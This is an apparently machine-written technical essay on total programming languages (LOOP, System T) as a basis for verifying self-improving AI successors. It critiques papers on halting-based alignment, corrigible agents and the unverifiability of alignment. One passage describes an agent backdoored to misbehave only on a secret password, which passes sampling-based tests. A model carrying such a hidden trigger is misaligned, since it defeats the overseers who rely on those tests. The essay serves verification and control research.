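A parser that accepts only LOOP programs guarantees that every successor halts, but a successor can halt and still return a harmful answer. Ruling this out would take a second test that reads a LOOP program and decides whether it ever produces a forbidden output, but no algorithm can do this for all LOOP programs.

### The halting problem inside a LOOP program

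Take any program q in a universal language, together with an input for it, and define

g(t) = 1 if q halts within t steps, and 0 otherwise.

A LOOP program can simulate q for t steps, so g is primitive recursive. If q searches for a whole-number square root of 9, taking one step for each number it tries, g(0) to g(3) are 0 and all later values are 1. If q searches for a whole-number square root of 2 instead, every value of g is 0.

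Let 1 be a forbidden output, such as a command that opens a valve. The program for g outputs 1 on some input exactly when q halts. An algorithm that could decide whether a LOOP program ever outputs 1 would therefore solve the halting problem. For any q, we could mechanically write the program for g and apply the algorithm to it.

Two levels of loops are enough for this. One can write q with instructions that add one to a register, subtract one, or jump if a register holds 0, since these suffice for every computable function. The program for g has one outer loop that runs t times and carries out the current instruction of q on each pass. Each instruction takes only short loops with no loops inside them.

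When every program halts, a self-improver can still answer any question about a program's behaviour on a fixed, finite list of inputs by running it on each one. It can also look for a forbidden output by trying the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. This search eventually finds a forbidden output if one exists, and otherwise never ends.

This difficulty also arises in programs that nobody designed to cause it. A short LOOP program can add up the divisors of t that are smaller than t and return 1 if t is odd and equal to their sum, which would make t an odd perfect number. Mathematicians have ruled out every t below 10^1500, but nobody knows whether the program returns 1 for any larger t.

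### Speed and code improvement

If and only if q never halts, the program for g computes the same function as a program that always returns 0. So a self-improver cannot, in general, decide whether a proposed successor computes the same function as the program it would replace.

It can't always tell whether the successor is fast, either. Meyer and Ritchie consider a program with loops nested n deep and ask whether its running time stays within some fixed number of applications of fₙ₋₁ to the largest input. They prove that no algorithm can answer this for all programs of depth n, for any n from 3 upwards. The function g shows why for n = 3:

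```
G = g(T)
M = 0
LOOP G
  M = T
END
F = f₃(M)
```

The first line stands for a program of depth 2 and the last for one of depth 3. If q never halts, M stays at 0 and the last line takes almost no time, so the whole program runs within a time limit for depth 2. If q halts, the program computes a tower of T twos for every large enough T, which takes longer than any such limit allows. An algorithm that could distinguish these cases would decide whether q halts.

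Some programs are easy to analyse. If a program sets T to 0 and then puts a long piece of code inside LOOP T, it executes only one instruction. An analyser can look for this pattern and many others, but infinitely many exceptions always remain.

Meyer and Ritchie show that no algorithm can find every improvement to every LOOP program, where an improvement is a change that reduces the number of instructions or the depth of the loops without increasing the running time. For example, an algorithm that always found the shortest equivalent program would reduce the program for g to the empty program exactly when q never halts. This is because all registers except the inputs start at 0, so the empty program computes the function that always returns 0.

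A self-improver therefore has no general way to tell whether its own code can still be improved. Meyer and Ritchie did not think this mattered much in practice, because a compiler can improve many common programs without being perfect. A self-improver can do the same with a list of rewriting rules, each proved to preserve the function the program computes.

### Where equivalence becomes undecidable

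Tsichritzis (1970), in *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs*, gave an algorithm that decides whether two LOOP programs of depth 1 compute the same function. At depth 2 the problem is undecidable. Programs of depth 1 can add their inputs, test whether a number is 0, and divide by a constant. For example, this one leaves 0 in A if X is even and 1 if X is odd:

```
A = 0
B = 1
LOOP X
  C = A
  A = B
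  B = C
END
```

Programs at depth 1 cannot multiply two inputs or tell which is larger, but deciding whether two such programs are equivalent can still be slow. *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence* (Hunt, Constable and Sahni, 1980) classifies this problem as NP-complete, and every known algorithm for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

Beck (1975), in *Zur Entscheidbarkeit der funktionalen Äquivalenz*, located the boundary more precisely by adding instructions to the depth-1 language. Equivalence remains decidable with an instruction that subtracts one from a register and leaves 0 unchanged. A single loop can then subtract one input from another. Equivalence becomes undecidable if the language also has the instruction X = Y + Z, because a single loop can then multiply:

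```
Z = 0
LOOP X
  Z = Z + Y
END
```

With multiplication, programs can evaluate polynomials. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that, for any program q, one can construct a polynomial equation that has a solution in whole numbers exactly when q halts. A program of depth 1 in Beck's larger language can return 0 if its inputs solve the equation and 1 otherwise. This program and one that always returns 1 are equivalent exactly when q never halts.

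The values in these programs grow no faster than polynomials, so undecidability does not depend on enormous numbers or running times. Beck proves the same for the lowest of Grzegorczyk's classes, whose functions grow at most linearly.

Polynomials also show that one question about a class can be decidable while another is not. We can decide whether two ordinary polynomials compute the same function by multiplying them out and comparing their coefficients. But no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial with whole-number coefficients ever equals 0 on whole-number inputs. Being able to decide equivalence therefore does not guarantee that we can check whether a program ever produces a forbidden output, such as 0.

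Beck points out that a contrived way of encoding programs makes equivalence decidable for all primitive recursive functions. The LOOP programs are listed from shortest to longest, and each is compared with every earlier program on more and more inputs. Each comparison finishes because every program halts. A program receives the next free number once it has been found to differ from each earlier program on some input. Exactly one program for each function receives a number, so two numbers stand for the same function only if they are equal.

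No algorithm can turn every LOOP program into the number of its function, because it would also decide whether two LOOP programs are equivalent, which is undecidable. This encoding therefore does not help a self-improver that receives its successors as source text.

### Classes whose behaviour is decidable

A designer who wants to decide how a program behaves, as well as whether it halts, has to use a narrower class of programs or ask only about a limited number of steps.

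| Class | What its programs can do | Main limitation | Cost of looking for a forbidden output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free programs on inputs of L bits | Compute any function of L bits, for example with a neural network of fixed size | They cannot accept longer inputs | Up to 2^L runs |
| Finite-state programs | Process inputs of any length, as in simple controllers and network protocols | They cannot count without limit, for example to match brackets nested to any depth | Proportional to the number of states and transitions; n bits of memory give up to 2^n states |
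| Programs definable in Presburger arithmetic | Add, subtract, compare and divide by constants, on numbers of any size | They cannot multiply two inputs | At least doubly exponential in the length of the question, in the worst case |
| Any program, for its first H steps | Anything a program can do in H steps | The answer does not cover later steps | Up to b^H runs, if b different inputs can arrive at each step |

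A finite-state program with 1,000 states that reads one of 256 characters at a time has 256,000 transitions. A search that starts from the initial state and follows each transition once finds every state the program can reach, and an ordinary computer finishes it in well under a second. The search can take far longer if the program stores its state in memory, because 100 bits can represent about 10^30 states. The designer then has to hope that only a small fraction are reachable or that a verification tool can treat many of them together.

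Presburger arithmetic consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition and equality, logical words such as "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number". Mojżesz Presburger found an algorithm that decides, for every such statement, whether it is true. Beck uses Presburger arithmetic for the depth-1 programs with subtraction, translating each program into a formula that relates its inputs to its result.

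For example, suppose a program reads a temperature x and sets the power y of a heater to 100 − 2x, or to 0 if that would be negative. Its formula is

Either 100 = y + x + x, or y = 0 and there is a number z with 100 + z = x + x.

The designer wants the heater to stay off at 50 degrees and above, so the algorithm checks whether y is 0 for all x and y that satisfy the formula with x at least 50. It returns yes, a result that covers infinitely many temperatures. If the programmer had typed 110 instead of 100, it would return no, because the power at 50 degrees would be 10.

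This result covers one run of the program. If the program runs repeatedly, with each run taking the numbers from the last as input, its behaviour may become undecidable again. Adding one, subtracting one and testing for 0 are all definable in Presburger arithmetic, and repeating such steps is enough to simulate any program.

One can still prove many facts about repeated steps with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose a pump moves one litre at a time between two tanks, in either direction, as long as the source tank is not empty. Let a and b be the number of litres in tanks A and B. At the start a is 10 and b is 0, and B overflows if b exceeds 10. The condition a + b = 10 holds at the start, each step preserves it, and it implies that b is at most 10. Presburger's algorithm can check all three facts, which together prove that B never overflows,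 however long the pump runs. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every safe program, but someone who has found one can supply it with the program.

### Successors that arrive with a proof

An invariant is one kind of proof that can accompany a successor. More generally, the self-improver can require each successor to come with a formal proof of a statement such as "for every input x, this program does not return 1". The proof checker has to check each line and confirm that the last line is the required statement about this exact program. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced the idea in the 1990s as proof-carrying code and applied it to small programs that filter network packets inside an operating system's kernel.

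Such a proof can be short even though it covers every input. For the square-root search on 2, a proof that g is always 0 takes a few lines. The squares of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1, and the square of every larger number is at least 4, so the search never succeeds.

The self-improver cannot adopt a safe successor that nobody has proved safe. For some safe successors, no proof exists in the chosen theory. One such program takes a number t and returns 1 if the t-th possible proof in that theory proves 0 = 1, and 0 otherwise. Proving that it never returns 1 would prove the theory's own consistency. Other safe programs have only extremely long proofs. No computable function of a program's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If one did, the self-improver could decide which programs have a proof by trying every proof up to that length, and no algorithm can decide this.

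The proof also covers only the property the designer wrote down. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement "the result is sorted". To rule this out, the designer has to add that the result contains the same elements as the input.

### The proposal to use only AI systems that halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the preprint, has a stronger title but repeats the claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable.

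If the function that judges outputs accepts only 0, g is a counterexample, because all its outputs are acceptable exactly when q never halts. The claim is correct when inputs have a fixed length, as with their neural network. With 20-bit inputs, t is at most 1,048,575, so checking g on every input reveals only whether q halts within about a million steps.

A sounder part of the proposal is to build systems from components and operations proved to be aligned. This method requires a proof that each operation preserves alignment. For example, suppose an output is acceptable if it is at most twice the input. A program that doubles its input always passes, but running two of them in sequence turns 1 into 4, which exceeds the limit of 2.

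Melo and colleagues also suggest giving an AI system a reason to stop. Its utility is R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that increases with running time t. They require the cost to exceed every possible reward after some time, but these conditions don't guarantee that the system stops. Suppose the best reward available at time t is 50 − 1/t and the cost is 60 − 1/(2t). The utility of stopping at time t is then −10 − 1/(2t), which keeps rising, so the system always does better by waiting one more step. Their example of an exponential cost avoids this, because the added cost of each further step eventually exceeds any possible gain in reward. It still gives the system only an incentive to stop. Whether the system does stop depends on whether it maximises this utility, which someone has to verify.

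### Corrigible agents and a fixed horizon

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies corrigible AI systems, which accept shutdown and correction by humans. The design gives an agent five goals, in decreasing order of weight: wait for human approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, an agent that maximises their weighted sum behaves corrigibly in a one-round game.

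A second theorem covers many rounds and allows for errors in what the agent has learned, but its assumptions are very restrictive. Let γ be the discount factor, which is the value of a reward one round later relative to an immediate one. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The smallest margin is less than the smallest of these weights, and so less than M/4. It can exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ) only if γ is below 1/9. Designers usually choose values such as 0.9 or 0.99 for agents that have to plan ahead, and the theorem does not apply at those values.

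Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that takes a forbidden action if a given program halts and otherwise does nothing. This agent can simulate one more step of the program in each round. Every round then ends quickly, so the result also holds for agents whose computation in each round always halts.

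Nayebi mentions restricting agents to a decidable class but thinks people are unlikely to do it, and instead considers only violations within a fixed number of steps, H. According to the paper's Proposition 5, a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The algorithm can use queries that protect private data, and a verifier can confirm the result without learning anything else about the agent.

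The words "exactly zero" make this claim very doubtful. Suppose the environment randomly chooses values for the 100 true-or-false variables in a logical formula, and the agent takes the forbidden action if those values make the formula true. The probability of a violation in the first step is then zero if and only if no values make the formula true. A fast way to decide this for every formula would solve satisfiability, an NP-complete problem, and few complexity theorists believe it has a fast randomised algorithm.

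Sampling can support a weaker claim. If an agent violates corrigibility in at least 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no violation in 460 independent runs is less than 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about 4.6 million runs. These figures apply only if the test environment resembles the one the agent will operate in. An agent that misbehaves only when it receives a certain 100-bit password would pass, and anyone who knew the password could still trigger the behaviour.

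### A reply based on self-modification

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to reply directly to Melo and colleagues. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement is true in every finite structure. Checking a system on one finite computer is decidable, but checking it on finite computers of every size is not. Similarly, we can compute g(t) for any particular t but cannot decide whether g is 0 for every t. The objection is correct if successors can receive more memory or longer inputs without limit. If the hardware is fixed, the problem remains decidable, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

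Gumbau Mezquita attributes the difficulty to generality, and contrasts narrow systems, whose logic is decidable, with general ones that can run any program. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. LOOP falls between narrow and general systems, because all its programs halt but their behaviour is still undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita writes that a system with repeated multiplication is already Turing-complete, but LOOP has multiplication and exponentiation without being Turing-complete.

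The main new theorem is about a system that changes itself by a fixed rule. Under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next change will alter its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know the current program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be.

This conclusion does not follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In that example, "safe" means that the program halts on every input, and the rule produces a program that runs forever on every input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "it will not stay safe" is right whenever the current program is safe.

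The conclusion is true for other update rules, even in a total language. A LOOP program can return 0 on every input and also contain the code of some program q that it never uses. Suppose its update rule extracts q and writes the program for g. The current program is safe, but its successor is safe exactly when q never halts.

A system whose function keeps changing can have a permanent guarantee of safety, contrary to another of Gumbau Mezquita's claims. Suppose every program must return an even number, and each update adds 2 to all results. The function changes every time, but a one-line proof shows that the results stay even forever. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but counts this as a loss of generality.

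Another theorem in the paper concerns verifiers that observe a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs at each stage. A program can behave correctly on exactly those inputs and wrongly on all others, and can do so again after every update. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it does not apply to a verifier that reads the program's text or a proof about it. Gumbau Mezquita nevertheless treats every verifier that finishes as limited to a finite sample of behaviour. A parser for LOOP is a counterexample, because it finishes and establishes that a program halts on all inputs without running it.

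## What is lost in program length and speed

Even when a total language can compute a function, its shortest program for that function may be far longer than the shortest one in a universal language, and its fastest program may be slower. Mathematicians have proved that both losses occur, but only for extreme functions or for particular kinds of loops, so a self-improving program may rarely encounter them.

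LOOP gives a simple example of the loss in length. Suppose a program without inputs has to produce A(m, m), where A is Ackermann's function and m is a million. In a universal language, this takes a short definition of A and the digits of m, perhaps ten lines. A LOOP program needs at least a million instructions. By the Bounding Theorem, a program with k instructions whose registers all start at 0 can produce at most the number reached by starting from 0 and applying fₖ k + 1 times. The first application gives 1, and the remaining k give fₖ₊₁(k). This is smaller than A(m, m) = fₘ(m) whenever k is less than m.

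If we replace a million with 2^1,000,000, the universal program grows by a few characters, but the LOOP program needs at least 2^1,000,000 instructions. System T can define A in two lines, so it has short programs for both numbers. But for some other functions, even its shortest programs are much longer than universal ones, and the same is true of every total language of any practical use.

### Blum's size theorem

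Manuel Blum published the general result in *On the size of machines* (1967). For any computable function f on whole numbers, however fast it grows, the total language can compute some function h that has a much shorter program in a universal language. If that shorter program is s characters long, every program for h in the total language is longer than f(s) characters.

One can prove this by combining the diagonal argument with a finite table. Call the total language L, and let eval(i, x) be the result of the L program with code i on input x. We can assume that f never decreases, since otherwise we could replace it with a larger function that never does. For any number n, define

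hₙ(i) = eval(i, i) + 1 if i is the code of an L program of at most f(n) characters, and 0 otherwise.

1. L can compute hₙ. Only finitely many programs have at most f(n) characters, so an L program can contain a table of their codes with the right result for each, and return 0 for every other input.
2. No L program of at most f(n) characters computes hₙ. If the program with code i did, it would return eval(i, i) on input i, but hₙ(i) is one more than that.
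3. A universal language can compute hₙ with a program that contains a membership test for L, an evaluator for L, a program for f, and the number n. Only n varies, so the length of this program is a constant c plus the number of digits in n.
4. For large enough n, this length is at most n. Every L program for hₙ is longer than f(n), and therefore longer than f of the universal program's length.

Suppose c is 10,000 and f(n) = 2ⁿ. With n = 10,005, the universal program has 10,005 characters, while the shortest L program has more than 2^10,005, a number with 3,012 digits.

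The proof needs only a decidable test for membership, a guarantee that every program halts, and the ability to write finite tables. LOOP, System T, System F and F-omega all qualify. The theorem also holds for functions that return only yes or no. To see this, let hₙ(i) be 1 if i is the code of a short enough program and eval(i, i) is 0, and let it be 0 otherwise.

A stronger total language can contain the evaluator for L, and then it has short programs for all these hₙ. The theorem also applies to the stronger language, but with a different set of functions.

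### The short programs are slow

The short program for hₙ is useless in practice. Computing one value may require running an enormous L program on its own code, and even a short LOOP program can run for longer than anyone can wait.

A universal-language program can be vastly shorter than every equivalent program in L only if it is slow. Suppose a universal-language program q always finishes within b(x) steps on input x, and L can compute the limit b. If L also has a step-limited evaluator, as LOOP does, it can compute the same function by running q for b(x) steps. This L program is as long as q and a program for b combined, plus a constant for the evaluator. If every L program for the function is vastly longer than q, then every L program for b must also be very long. So q must exceed every time limit that has a short L program.

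For hₙ, this happens on only finitely many inputs. If i is not the code of an L program of at most f(n) characters, the short program only has to check this and return 0. Someone with the table for hₙ could look up an answer quickly, but producing the table requires running all those programs.

Suppose every successor of a self-improving program has to answer within 1000·s² steps on an input of s characters. This limit takes only a few characters to write, so any universal-language successor that meets it has an equivalent in LOOP that is longer by at most a fixed amount, whatever the successor does. That amount could be large relative to a small program, but an evaluator as long as Greg Brown's System T reducer would add only about 3% to a ten-megabyte successor.

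### Whether the termination proof makes the program long

In *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems*, Harper explains Blum's theorem by saying that a program in a total language must have its termination proof "baked into the code itself". In a universal language, the programmer can keep the proof elsewhere. This description fits the greatest common divisor program with a countdown, where the extra argument expresses the fact that the sum of the inputs falls. It also fits the program that runs q for b(x) steps, where b serves as a termination proof.

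This explanation fits the finite table less well. A table contains no loops, so it plainly halts, and it is long only because it lists the answers one by one. The short program for hₙ also has a short termination proof: every L program halts, so an evaluator for L halts when it runs one. But no short L program can use this fact, and Harper is right that any time limit for the short program must be long when written in L.

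Harper also concedes that the theorem guarantees only one bad case, which might never arise in practice. He gives the greatest common divisor as a natural problem that causes trouble, but it is not evidence of a large increase in length, because the countdown adds only one argument, one equation and a line to start the count. The small number of annotations in the Liquid Haskell study also suggests that the increase is small for ordinary code.

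Some systems, such as NuPRL, keep the proof separate from the code. The theorem still applies to them if we count the proof as part of the program. If we count only the code, the finite-table argument fails at step 3, because no algorithm can decide which pieces of code have a termination proof of any length. A self-improver could check the proof once, delete it and keep the short code.

### Whether all useful functions are primitive recursive

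There is a strong argument that every function people use in practice is primitive recursive. If a program computes a function within 2^(2^x) steps on input x, a LOOP program can calculate this limit and simulate that many steps, so the function is primitive recursive. For x = 10, the limit has 309 digits. The same reasoning works for a taller tower of exponents of any fixed height, and nobody waits for programs that exceed such limits.

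Jones (2001), in *The expressive power of higher-order types*, considers it of little practical interest that recursion on functions can solve more problems than recursion on numbers. The primitive recursive functions already include solutions to every problem in NP and to many far harder ones.

The thesis has exceptions. Millions of people use Python interpreters, which compute a partial function. Another exception is a total function. Engineers use Petri nets, which model a process as tokens that move between places by fixed rules, to check whether a system can reach a particular state. This question is decidable, but in 2021 Jérôme Leroux and, independently, Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski proved that no primitive recursive algorithm answers it for every net. In practice, people stop an interpreter or a reachability checker that takes too long. With a step limit as an extra input,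 both compute primitive recursive functions.

A search restricted to LOOP would therefore miss few of the functions that anyone needs, but the thesis does not establish whether the LOOP programs for the rest are fast enough.

### Running time within a constant factor

With the right basic operations, LOOP programs can often stay within a constant factor of the running time of unrestricted programs. Meyer and Ritchie's original LOOP has no instruction for subtracting one, so it must use a loop, which executes 2,000,001 instructions to subtract one from a million.

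Suppose we add that instruction and a conditional. One can then turn most programs into LOOP programs with only a constant-factor slowdown. Let q be a universal-language program that always halts, and let C be a LOOP program that always runs for at least as many steps as q. C acts as a clock:

1. After each instruction of C, insert code that carries out one step of q. As in Meyer and Ritchie's method for reducing loop depth, a flag for each instruction of q shows which one comes next.
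2. When q finishes, set all of C's registers to 0, and set them to 0 again after every later instruction of C. Any loop that C has yet to start will then make no passes.
3. Let the loops that C has already started make their remaining passes. Each of these passes now takes a fixed number of instructions.

No register can hold more than the largest input plus the number of instructions executed so far, which limits the number of remaining passes. If q takes T steps and the largest input is x, the combined program takes at most a constant times (x + T) instructions. If q takes at least x steps, this is at most a constant times T, even if the clock alone would have run much longer.

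The constant may be large, because the program checks a flag for each of q's instructions at every step. A compiler that kept the original loop structure would probably give a smaller one.

The term x can be a more serious problem. A ten-digit input may be as large as 9,999,999,999, but an algorithm that works on its digits may need only a few hundred steps. In a language like FOR, which stores data as lists and uses a list's length to set the number of passes through a loop, x becomes the length of the input. Most algorithms read all their input anyway, so they lose only a constant factor. A self-improver that searches for fast successors in such a language is therefore unlikely to miss much, if it can find a suitable clock for each one.

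### The minimum of two numbers

The losses are larger for algorithms that stop before they have counted through a large input. Colson's example is a program that finds the minimum of x and y by subtracting one from both until either reaches 0.

Moschovakis proves that no primitive recursive program can match its speed in implementations that evaluate arguments first, and credits this result to Daniel Fredholm. In any primitive recursive program whose only basic arithmetic operation is adding one, a loop that always makes the same number of passes, such as five, can be replaced with that many copies of its body. This may reveal other loops with a fixed number of passes, but the process eventually ends.

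If no loops remain, the program can only add one, so it returns either a constant or an input plus a constant. The minimum of x and y is neither, so in every program for it at least one loop remains. At least one of the remaining loops has a number of passes that does not depend on the result of another loop, and that number can only be an input plus a constant. The program therefore takes at least x steps on every pair of inputs, or at least y steps on every pair, and is slow whenever the input that the loop counts is much larger than the other.

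A small addition to LOOP removes this difficulty. Andary, Patrou and Valarcher (2010), in *A representation theorem for primitive recursive algorithms*, start from a LOOP language with conditionals and subtraction of one, which still cannot compute the minimum in time proportional to the smaller number. They add an instruction, exit, that stops the whole program:

```
R = X
C = Y
LOOP X
  C = C - 1
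  if C is 0, set R = Y and exit
END
```

With X = 1000 and Y = 2, C reaches 0 on the second pass, and the program exits with the result 2. Without exit, the loop would make another 998 passes and leave the same result. Every program still halts after adding exit to the language, because exit can only make a program stop sooner. The language also computes the same functions, since a program without exit could set a flag and then do nothing on the remaining passes.

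Andary and colleagues prove that, once exit is added, the language has a program for every algorithm with a primitive recursive running time, and that this program is slower than the algorithm by at most a constant factor. They define algorithms as abstract state machines, Yuri Gurevich's model in which each step applies fixed rules to change stored values. The basic arithmetic operations are adding and subtracting one. The clock construction suggests why adding exit works. If the combined program exits as soon as q finishes, it skips the remaining passes of its loops, and the term x disappears.

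So the minimum is slow to compute because the loops cannot end early, and a total language does not need that restriction. A designer who chooses bounded loops should include an exit instruction. The kernel function `bpf_loop`, for example, lets a program end a bounded loop early.

### What System T changes

System T has a fast program for the minimum if the implementation evaluates an argument only when it needs the value:

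min = λx. R (λy.0) (λf.λi.λy. R 0 (λz.λj. S (f j)) y) x

The outer recursor builds a function of y. In its step, `f` stands for the function that computes the minimum with x − 1. The inner recursor returns 0 if y is 0. Otherwise it returns one more than `f` applied to y − 1, ignoring `z`, its own result for y − 1. For example, min 1000 2 becomes S (min 999 1), then S (S (min 998 0)), which is 2.

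If the implementation evaluates arguments first, the outer recursor has to build all 1000 functions before it can use the last one. The inner recursor also computes every value of `z`, even though the program ignores them. According to Andary and colleagues, Colson and Fredholm proved that no System T program implements the fast algorithm under this order of evaluation.

The fast program needs both higher types, which let recursion build functions, and an evaluator that skips unused arguments. The evaluator alone is not enough, because Colson's original theorem already covers primitive recursion on numbers with delayed evaluation.

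Strong normalization guarantees that both orders of evaluation end with the same result, but they can take very different numbers of steps. A self-improver that compares the speed of System T successors should therefore measure it on the implementation that will run them.

### Greatest common divisors

Moschovakis proves the lower bound for greatest common divisors in a similar way. The allowed basic operations, such as addition and halving, are all piecewise linear, meaning that the inputs can be divided into finitely many cases with a linear formula for each. Halving, for example, is x/2 for even numbers and (x − 1)/2 for odd ones.

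If every loop in a program makes a fixed number of passes, one can again replace each loop with copies of its body. The resulting program only combines piecewise linear operations, so it computes a piecewise linear function. A program that computes any other function must contain a loop whose number of passes grows in proportion to the inputs along some infinite sequence of inputs.

The greatest common divisor of x·3^x and x·2^x is x. For x = 2 the numbers are 18 and 8, and for x = 3 they are 81 and 24. If the function were piecewise linear, a single formula would have to give x for infinitely many of these pairs:

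a·x·3^x + b·x·2^x + c = x

For large x, the first term would dominate unless a is 0, and the second would then dominate unless b is 0. That leaves c = x, which can hold for only one x. So the greatest common divisor is not piecewise linear, and every primitive recursive program that computes it from these operations takes time proportional to x + y on infinitely many pairs. By contrast, Stein's algorithm needs at most about 120 rounds for two inputs near a billion.

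More processors would not recover the lost speed, because Moschovakis already counts time as if the machine could evaluate all the arguments of a function at once and combine functions in no time. Only successive passes of a loop add to the total.

Euclid's algorithm repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller. Remainder is not piecewise linear, so Moschovakis left open whether a primitive recursive program could match Euclid's algorithm if remainder were a basic operation. According to a note added before publication, Lou van den Dries proved that no such program could. He also showed that the corresponding lower bound fails for some other functions.

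These lower bounds depend on the language's loops as well as its basic operations. Andary and colleagues report that Stein's algorithm keeps its logarithmic running time in LOOP with exit, provided halving is a basic operation. Turner's function for binary digits also removes the problem. In a language with neither feature, a self-improver could be stuck with slow programs however long it searches.

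### Recursion in programs that cannot build data

Jones studies a much more severe restriction. His programs take a list of bits and answer yes or no. They can take the list apart but cannot build new lists. He compares programs that may use any recursion with those limited to fold, the list version of primitive recursion, in which a function processes the elements one after another. The comparison depends on which values a program can pass to its functions:

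| Values a program can pass to its functions | Problems it can solve with any recursion | Problems it can solve with fold only |
|---|---|---|
| Bits and parts of the input | Those solvable in polynomial time | Those solvable with logarithmic memory |
| Also functions on these values | Exponential time | Polynomial time |
| Also functions on those functions | Doubly exponential time | Polynomial memory |
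| One level higher | Triply exponential time | Exponential time |

The number of possible arguments explains the column for unrestricted recursion. A list of 20 bits has 21 parts that a program can reach by removing elements from the front, including the whole list and the empty one. A function of two such parts has only 441 possible pairs of arguments, so an evaluator can compute each answer once and save it. If the program can also pass functions from parts to bits, there are 2^21, or about two million, such functions.

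Unrestricted recursion solves more problems than fold in every row of the table except possibly the first. The first row depends on whether some problems solvable in polynomial time cannot be solved in logarithmic memory, which has been an open question since the early 1970s. Jones assumes that strongly normalizing languages use only primitive recursion. From this he concludes that they solve fewer problems than unrestricted programs at the same level, and he suggests that extracting programs from proofs has an inherent weakness.

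But a total language can allow more than fold. Turner's rules, for example, accept recursion in which one argument gets smaller, or stays the same while a second gets smaller. Two copies of a 99-bit list can then act as a countdown with 10,000 positions, because each copy has 100 possible lengths, from 99 down to 0. The program shortens the second copy one element at a time. When that copy is empty, the program removes one element from the first and restores the second from another copy of the input.

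With enough such copies, this countdown can run longer than any chain of unfinished calls in a halting program from the first row. The chain can't repeat a call with the same arguments, or the program would run forever, so its length is at most polynomial in the input's length. Every polynomial-time problem therefore has a program that follows Turner's rules and builds no data. Any loss in the first row comes from the restriction to fold, which a designer can avoid without giving up guaranteed halting.

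Ordinary successors can build lists and trees, so fold alone lets them compute every primitive recursive function. Jones's table is more relevant to a successor that reads its input but has very little memory of its own, such as a small controller.

His method of saving answers is useful more widely. He gives the example of a wasteful program that returns true for an empty list. For any other list, it calls itself on the list without its first element. If the result is true, it repeats the call and returns the new result. Otherwise, it returns false.

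The function always returns true, so each call on a non-empty list makes two more calls. For a list of 40 elements, that is 2^41 − 1 calls, or about 2.2 trillion. An evaluator that saves each answer computes only 41 answers. A self-improver can add this saving of answers to any function whose result depends only on its arguments. It doesn't have to test each successor for equivalence, because one general proof shows that the results stay the same and that a program that halted before will still halt.
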